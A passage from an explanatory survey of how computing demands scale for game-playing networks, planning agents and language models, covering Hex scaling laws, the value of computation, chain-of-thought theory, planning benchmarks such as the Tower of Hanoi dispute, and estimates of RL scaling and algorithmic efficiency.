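The second column counts every arrangement of black, white and empty squares, including some that can't occur in a game. On the 5×5 board, training takes more operations than there are arrangements, so learning saves no compute over listing them all. On the 9×9 board, there are over 10²² times as many arrangements as training operations. Learning therefore greatly slows the growth in compute, but compute still grows exponentially with the length of the board's side. Accepting play 200 points below perfect cuts compute by a factor of 2.5 on every board, so it still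 grows sevenfold per step.

The factor of seven is uncertain because it depends on how the networks are rated. When Jones rated every network against a single strong opponent instead, the curves had the same shape, but the fitted numbers imply growth of nearly ten times per step. The general pattern is better supported. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. A developer with a new problem can likewise train on small versions, fit a curve, and estimate how much compute the full-size version needs before training on it.

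Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed per move for the same rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. He had expected search during play to require much less compute than training. His explanation is that search during play has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

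Whether extra training reduces total compute depends on how many moves the network will play. Suppose training took 10¹⁵ FLOP and the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP of search per move. Ten times the training would use an extra 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and cut the search to about 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP per move. The savings in search would exceed the extra training compute after about a million moves.

### Newer measurements in games and language models

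*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) applied the same approach to full chess. Braun trained a network for 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent, not counting the experiments that led to the final design. The network's rating was 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 searches per move, each following a line of play to a new position.

The next three tenfold increases in search added 469, 189 and 137 points. The last two gains are too close to tell apart with 100 games per match, but both are clearly smaller than the 469-point gain. Jones likewise found that more search eventually stops helping a given network.

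Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000 searches. The better evaluation therefore improved play about as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in searches. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even more one-sided result for Hex on a 13×13 board, where search with a heuristic found by language models won every game against search with a learned network, at every search budget tested. That network may have been weak, since neither program could match a specialised Hex engine.

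Language models that reason in text before answering also use more compute on larger problems. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved nearly all of a set of simple problems, such as deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros. On this task, its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the list, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing with reasoning switched off. An ordinary program can solve the same problem exactly with one counter. A general-purpose model can therefore use far more compute than an exact method where one exists.

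When a model fails to solve a problem, the number of tokens it used is a poor measure of how much compute the problem needs. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. The models seem to abandon lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. A better way to estimate demand is to compare the tokens needed to reach a fixed success rate, as Jones did with the compute needed to reach a fixed rating.

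### How much past progress came from compute

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with the computing power used in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It uses historical records because researchers can't rerun sixty years of weather forecasting, for example, on different amounts of hardware. Computing power statistically explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field, and steady gains in performance took exponentially growing compute.

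In chess, for example, if each extra move of look-ahead adds the same number of rating points and multiplies the work by six, a program needs six times the compute for each further gain of that size. The paper's finding describes the same relationship as the Hex formula, in which the rating rises with the logarithm of compute.

The percentages are weaker evidence about causes. Any two quantities that rise over decades will correlate, and algorithms and data improved along with hardware while the number of researchers grew. The 49% to 94% could therefore include much of the effect of better algorithms.

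A correlation between hardware speed and performance could be badly misleading in integer programming, a mathematical method for problems such as scheduling. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites estimates that better software made solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and that hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. Solver performance would correlate almost perfectly with hardware speed, even though software contributed at least as much to the improvement as hardware did.

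Running old software on new hardware, and new software on old hardware, separates the two directly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with programs for satisfiability, the logic problem described earlier. They gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best results were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 solved | 93 solved |
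| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 solved | 195 solved |

New hardware alone added 20 problems, new software alone added 33, and the two together added 122. Hardware's share of the progress is 20 out of 122, or 16%, if we count the hardware upgrade first, and the remaining 89, or 73%, if we count the software upgrade first. No single percentage describes what compute contributed, because much of the progress needed both.

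A similar test in chess gives a narrower range. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times the compute to match a 2021 version, while comparably priced processors had become only eight times faster. Hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement in rating, depending on how the total gap is measured. The test covered only very fast games.

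### Lower costs that still grow

For some problems, accepting an approximate answer reduces the growth in computing steps from exponential to polynomial. For a round trip through n cities where the direct road is never longer than a detour, a method known since the 1970s takes about n³ steps to find a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. A firm that accepts a trip within that limit can plan for far more cities than one that requires the shortest trip.

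More often, approximation reduces the compute needed, but further gains still take exponentially more. By the Hex formula, a method that needs a hundredth of the compute would give a one-time increase of 2.4 in the board size at which a given amount of compute achieves perfect play. After that, the board size would increase by about 1.2 a year if compute grew tenfold each year, and by only 0.36 a year if compute doubled each year.

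## How an AI agent plans within a fixed budget

A planning agent must repeatedly decide whether to keep computing or act on its best plan so far. More computation may lead to a better action, but it uses up the budget and delays the action.

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put a number on this choice, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition, which in words is:

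value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

Both terms include the computation itself and the best further computing to do after it. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act. A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit, even if it reveals a lot.

Suppose a van is waiting while a program chooses its road. Road A takes 40 minutes. Road B takes 30 or 60 minutes with equal probability, so it averages 45, and without further computing the program would choose A. A traffic simulation would show how long B takes today. Half the time the answer would be 30, and the van would save 10 minutes by taking B. Otherwise it would take A and save nothing, so the expected saving is 5 minutes. If the simulation takes 2 minutes, its net value is 5 − 2 = 3 minutes and the program should run it. If it takes 6, its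 net value is −1 minute and the van should leave on A at once.

The drawback of a computation here is the delay it causes, but it could also be the money or tokens it uses. When an agent has a fixed compute budget for many tasks, the drawback is what the same operations would have gained on another task, which is called their shadow price.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent can stop planning early only if it already has a usable plan. A*, the search method described earlier, doesn't produce a route until it finishes. An anytime algorithm finds a usable answer quickly and keeps improving it, so the agent can interrupt it at any point after that. LAMA, a widely used planning program, first finds any plan that works and then looks for better ones.

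With invented numbers, an anytime route planner might improve a delivery round like this:

| Minutes of computing | Driving time of best route | Total time | Saved by the last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 88 | 89 | 12 |
| 2 | 82 | 84 | 6 |
| 3 | 79 | 82 | 3 |
| 4 | 78 | 82 | 1 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 0.5 |

While one van waits, each minute of computing delays it by one minute, so the program should stop after three minutes, because a fourth would save only as much time as it takes. If four more vans were waiting for the same program, each minute of computing would add five minutes of waiting in total, and the program should stop after two.

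The program has to estimate the last column from earlier runs. The estimate works well if the savings shrink steadily, but if they come in jumps, the program may stop just before a large saving.

### Why choosing when to stop is itself costly

Many programs estimate the value of a computation by how much it would improve their decision if they acted immediately afterwards. This estimate takes little computing power, but it can be wrong.

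Suppose that road B crosses two bridges, each independently open with a probability of one half. B takes 20 minutes if both are open and 60 if not, while A still takes 40. Checking a bridge takes one minute. If the first bridge is open, B takes 40 minutes on average, the same as A. If it is closed, A is faster. The first check alone therefore saves no time, and its value under the one-step rule is −1 minute. But a program that checks the second bridge whenever the first is open would find both open a quarter of the time and save 20 minutes, an average saving of 5. Checking would take 1.5 minutes on average, because the second check is needed only half the time. The true value of starting to check is therefore 3.5 minutes.

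To find this out, a program has to consider sequences of computations. Ten checks can be run in about 3.6 million orders (10!), and each result may change which check should come next. Deciding what to compute is therefore a planning problem itself, a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the exact value of computation as intractable in general. Russell and Wefald had already recognised this, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018). The one-step rule is the practical compromise. Despite its blind spot, planners that use such rules have outperformed planners that don't estimate the value of their computations.

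### Reasoning tokens as steps of computation

A language model passes its text through the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. To carry out more sequential steps than those layers allow, it must write intermediate tokens, called its chain of thought, and use them as input for later tokens.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how much difference these tokens make for a transformer that reads an input of n tokens and may write a certain number of tokens before it answers.

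| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve | Can't always say where a ball under one of five cups ends up after n swaps |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory | Still can't always tell whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
| In proportion to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, and some other problems | Can follow the five cups |
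| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Can answer the question about the roads |

The "can't" entries assume that certain complexity classes differ, as nearly all researchers expect.

The positive results come from having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves and looks back to the last token written at that position. A computation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens. Conversely, if a transformer writes t tokens on an input of length n, a Turing machine can simulate it in roughly t² + n² steps. So the token limit works like a limit on running time. A transformer with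 a polynomial number of tokens therefore can't solve every STRIPS planning problem, unless P equals PSPACE.

These theorems apply only loosely to any particular model. They assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens. The positive results also require slightly modified layers, and they show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. The negative results rule out only perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a model may still answer correctly without intermediate tokens on every input of practical length. Even so, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain of thought allows them to simulate any Turing machine.

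### Longer reasoning or more attempts

An agent can spend extra tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. A single attempt that uses as many tokens as all ten is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 89% of the time. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, ten attempts raise it to only 1%, and longer reasoning is probably the better choice. Repeated attempts also need a way to recognise the right answer. They suit planning well because a program can check a plan by following it step by step.

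Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared these options at equal token budgets in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They paired reasoning models with versions that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the two kinds did about equally well. On easy puzzles, many short attempts matched or beat long reasoning. Long reasoning was better at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles both failed at every budget tested.

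More recent models generally gain from longer reasoning, but the gains vary by model and effort setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out data work for companies, ran models at several effort settings. Moving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from low to medium effort raised its score by 17.0 points, but the next two steps up added only 5.9 and 4.0. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same two steps added 14.9 and 11.5 points, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had no detectable gain beyond medium. A developer therefore can't assume that gains measured on one model will apply to another.

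Elaborate prompting can use much more compute without helping. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) found that the more elaborate strategies, such as having the model explore a tree of possible continuations, used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as asking directly, with no clear gain. The models they tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are now old.

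*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's rule to language models, so that a model would stop reasoning when no further step is worth the compute it uses. As with the route planner, the difficulty is that the model has to predict how much the next thousand tokens will help before it generates them.

### Early tests of planning

PlanBench, a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University built in 2022, was for years the main evidence that language models could not plan. Its core is 600 problems about stacking three to five blocks, which require plans of 2 to 16 steps. The "Mystery" versions replace the names of the actions and objects with misleading or random ones, which leaves the problem unchanged for an ordinary planning program.

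Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave these problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier language model, and 52.8% of the Mystery problems, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. They also altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly identified 27 of these as unsolvable, but for 54 it produced a complete plan anyway.

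Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program running on a personal computer, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on average and cost $42 per 100 problems. Another option is to have a cheaper language model propose plans to a program that checks them and sends back the faulty ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argues that this method can match o1 at much lower cost in some cases, and that any plan it returns is guaranteed to be correct.

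### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi. They gave the models up to 64,000 tokens and ran 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to near zero at around eight or nine discs. Reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though most of the budget was unused. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning models use extra compute.

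In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. Solving the puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. Writing out the moves for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but 13 discs would take about 82,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures.

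The reply also found that the experiment had wrongly counted unsolvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people.

Output limits can't explain why accuracy collapses on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, where the 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short, for example by saying that the pattern continues. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 discs and the impossible river crossings. They add that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Running out of room alone can't explain an error that early.

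*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable river crossings, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The size of the puzzle was therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

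Models do have a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but a sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence about its cause. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would solve 0.99³¹ = 73% of five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 8% of eight-disc puzzles and 0.6% of nine-disc puzzles. A steady error rate is therefore enough to produce a sudden drop, though it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with 10. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp drops in nine kinds of puzzle, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested, and attributes them to brittle rules of thumb. But the paper's own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which is the one used here, predicts a sharp drop without any change in how the model reasons.

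### What newer models can plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and its current version includes models from 2026. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each of eight areas, such as running a lift or delivering packages. The stacking problems had up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The ordinary planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

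| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 of 360 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner | 234 | 234 |

This overturns the general claim that language models can't plan. GPT-5 produced one correct plan of 1,729 steps, so language models aren't generally limited to plans of a hundred or so moves. But results vary widely by type of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The tests accepted any working plan, and ordinary planners keep a clear lead when the plan has to be the shortest possible. Ordinary planners also often need only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models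 run on clusters of GPUs.

Tests from autumn 2026 show that current models still become less accurate as the number of constraints grows. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) poses planning problems in Bangla, such as choosing purchases within a budget or coordinating appointments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced correct plans for 96% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones. In *MindTopo* (2026), which concerns how objects connect in space, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on the easy planning tasks, while people scored nearly 100%.

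Models have improved much more at recognising impossible requests. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 100% of the infeasible requests among BANGLAPLAN's easy problems and 99% among the hard ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report a rate under 10% on their own impossible tasks, but they tested older models. Training can also make a large difference. In *TSLM* (2026), a model trained to write out a whole tree of possibilities for a number puzzle identified 97 of 100 unsolvable cases, while models trained to write a single line of reasoning invented answers.

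### Telling three kinds of failure apart

When a model returns no valid plan, the token limit may have been too small, the method may have been poor, or the problem may have no solution. In the first case, only a higher limit or a method that needs fewer tokens will help. Changing one thing at a time is the way to find the cause.

| Cause | Raise only the token limit | Change only the method | What to look for |
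|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit too small | More successes | More successes if the new method uses fewer tokens | Correct steps up to the point where the output hits the limit |
| Poor method | Little or no change | More successes within the same limit | A wrong step, or a halt, well before the limit |
| No solution | No successes | No successes | A proof, or a complete search that finds no plan |

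A full list of moves for 13 discs exceeds a 64,000-token limit even if every move is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on the problems with random names. Rerunning those problems with a higher limit would show whether more tokens are enough. A model that stops before reaching its limit needs a different test, such as asking for the next few moves separately, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did.

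An experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues isolates the effect of poor method especially well. Their models either wrote a whole plan in advance or acted step by step, and could inspect the situation before each action. The step budget was large enough for an agent to read the task, plan everything and then carry out the plan, so acting step by step never had to be worse. Yet the best success rate on solvable tasks was 78% for complete plans and 40% for acting step by step. The agents mostly acted without inspecting the situation first, and a single action whose preconditions did not hold ended the attempt, which a larger budget would not have prevented.

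An agent's method can be poor because it chooses the wrong moves or because it loses track of what its correct moves did. *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes these two problems by giving the model the best strategy and asking it to write both the move and the resulting position at every step. If the moves follow the strategy but the positions are wrong, better advice about strategy won't help.

Repeated failure never proves that a problem has no solution. For river-crossing puzzles, a simple rule determines whether a solution exists. Any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds four or more people, but at most five pairs can cross if it holds three, and at most three pairs if it holds two. Few practical problems have such a rule, and a complete search may take exponential time.

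An agent without a proof can also use the value of computation to decide when to give up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution, and each attempt finds an existing solution half the time. The first attempt then has a 25% chance of succeeding. Each failure makes it more likely that no solution exists, so the next attempt's chance of success falls to 17%, then 10%, then 6%. If the computing for each attempt costs 8% of what a solution is worth, the agent should stop after three failures, even though there is still an 11% chance that a solution exists.

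## What more compute buys in capability, and what efficiency adds

In Hex, a network's rating rises with the logarithm of its training compute. Language models do many kinds of work and have no single rating, so researchers usually start with the loss, which they can measure exactly. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.9 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5.5%, and a loss of 2.6 means about 7.4%.

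### The scaling law for training loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. The best-known one for loss is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the training runs.

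Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with C operations to spend must choose between a larger model and more text. If the developer chooses well, both penalties shrink at the same rate as C grows, and the law becomes:

loss = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, set E at 1.9 and measured a γ of 0.093. They also quote a γ of 0.154 from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^−γ, which is 0.81 for the first value and 0.70 for the second. For a model that starts at a loss of 2.9, with E at 1.9 in both cases for simplicity, the results are:

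| Training compute | Loss if γ = 0.093 | Loss if γ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Halving the part of the loss above E takes about 1,700 times the compute with the lower γ and about 90 times with the higher one, so a small error in γ makes a large difference to a long-range forecast.

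Kaplan and colleagues published an influential set of these laws in 2020 and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so that with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Later researchers traced Kaplan's result to the small size of the models, an incomplete count of their parameters and one unsuitable training setting. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023, switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.7, if developers really had been following Kaplan. The Kaplan and Hoffmann studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they cover only pre-training, the first stage in making a current model.

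### From loss to completed tasks

A developer can't tell from a lower loss how many more tasks the model will complete. The loss is an average over all the text, and few of the text's tokens are answers to sums or lines of working code, so a model could become much better at arithmetic while its loss barely changed. Losses measured on different collections of text are also hard to compare, since some text is easier to predict.

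Most useful tasks also take many steps, and as in the Tower of Hanoi, a small change in per-step accuracy greatly affects the chance of finishing the whole task. On a 100-step job where errors are not corrected, raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99.5% raises the share of finished jobs from 13% to 61%.

Developers also train models further after pre-training. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making its pre-training more efficient. For these reasons, most studies of recent models use benchmark scores instead of loss. A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and flattening as it nears 100%.

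### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. OpenAI trained o1 with RL and published two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more RL during training, and the other the effect of more inference compute, meaning longer reasoning before each answer.

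In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of the two charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, roughly fits this estimate, since the score rose from 26% to 88% over the same increase.

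RL was still a good investment at first because developers started with so little of it. If RL compute begins at 1% of pre-training compute, repeated tenfold increases affect total training compute as follows:

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

By Ord's rule, each row brings about the same improvement as letting the model reason for three times as long. In the second row, that improvement requires 9% more training compute, a small increase compared with tripling the compute used for every answer. In the last row, it requires 5.5 times as much training compute as before. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025.

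Ord concludes that the gains RL can deliver with little compute are nearly exhausted and that further progress will come mostly from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. He argues that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, because longer reasoning only gives the same model more time.

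Ord also estimates that matching the gain from one full generation of GPT models, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute, would take about a million times the RL compute. This figure is much less certain. It assumes that 100 times the training compute has the same effect as 1,000 times the inference compute. Jones, whose work on Hex is one of Ord's sources, found that each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search, so a hundredfold increase would replace about a 225-fold one (15²). With 225 in place of 1,000, Ord's method gives about 50,000 times the RL compute.

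Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but considers the evidence on RL too thin to support the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and each chart has only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope of the o1 chart would reduce the 10,000 figure to 100.

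The reply's other point is that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

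Ord and Epoch AI partly answer different questions. A company that needs the most capable model today has to pay for its long reasoning, but one that can wait a year pays far less for the same work. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in cost could slow. Models below a certain size may not be able to do demanding work at all, and small models that learn by imitating large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

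### Falling prices and rising bills

Prices show the same two trends. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

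If the best model's run on a benchmark costs $1,000 today, then on these trends the same score would cost $100 to $200 a year later, while a run with the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Compute will therefore seem to be becoming either less or more of a constraint, depending on which of the two later prices someone looks at.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers and from better chips. Gundlach and Lynch's team separated these effects by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, and removing the fall in hardware prices. Prices still fell by about a factor of 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, uses their result for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, which is a factor of 3.22 a year (90% confidence interval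 1.54 to 6.75). Hardware contributes a further factor of about 1.3, so the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

Some bills also rise because models take on larger tasks, as Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a model spends ten times as much on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's is unchanged. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human on tasks at their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. This percentage has not risen as models have improved. Larger tasks explain rising bills well for long programming jobs, but less well for a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, where the tasks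 stay the same size.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, researchers say that it triples effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, so a developer that uses ten times the compute and a method three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Efficiency is harder to measure than chips, and published estimates of its growth range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

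*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pre-training efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. A second study by Ho and others, from December 2025, found a factor of 6 a year with its main method, and 10 and 20 with two alternatives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 or 60 a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies and gives an overall guess of about 10.

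| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Ho and others, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20 | 2 to 200 | Catching up, including later training |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |

The ranges overlap so much that the studies may not disagree. The first range, 1.5 to 64, comes from Epoch AI's recalculation with newer data.

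MIRI's two figures come from the same data and differ because of the method used to summarise it. For each level of capability, its researcher found each model that had reached that level with less training compute than any before it, and drew a line through these models to see how fast the requirement fell. The rate varied by level. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with weights chosen by judgement was about 60-fold.

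When there are few models at each capability level, a single pair can greatly change the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. OpenAI and xAI use different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much either company improved in a month.

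One study's statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the study's growth estimate too low, or up to nine times too high.

The studies also measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. A follower can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, while the leader has to find the next improvement. A rate of 16 or 60 may therefore be reasonable for a follower but far too high for the leader. Scores can also rise because developers train for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

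A simpler estimate compares two models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. From this pair, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. This is only one pair on one test, but it supports a severalfold yearly gain without complicated modelling.

### Better data and gains that appear only at large scale

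A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models have fairly similar designs, so Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms can explain such a large gain.

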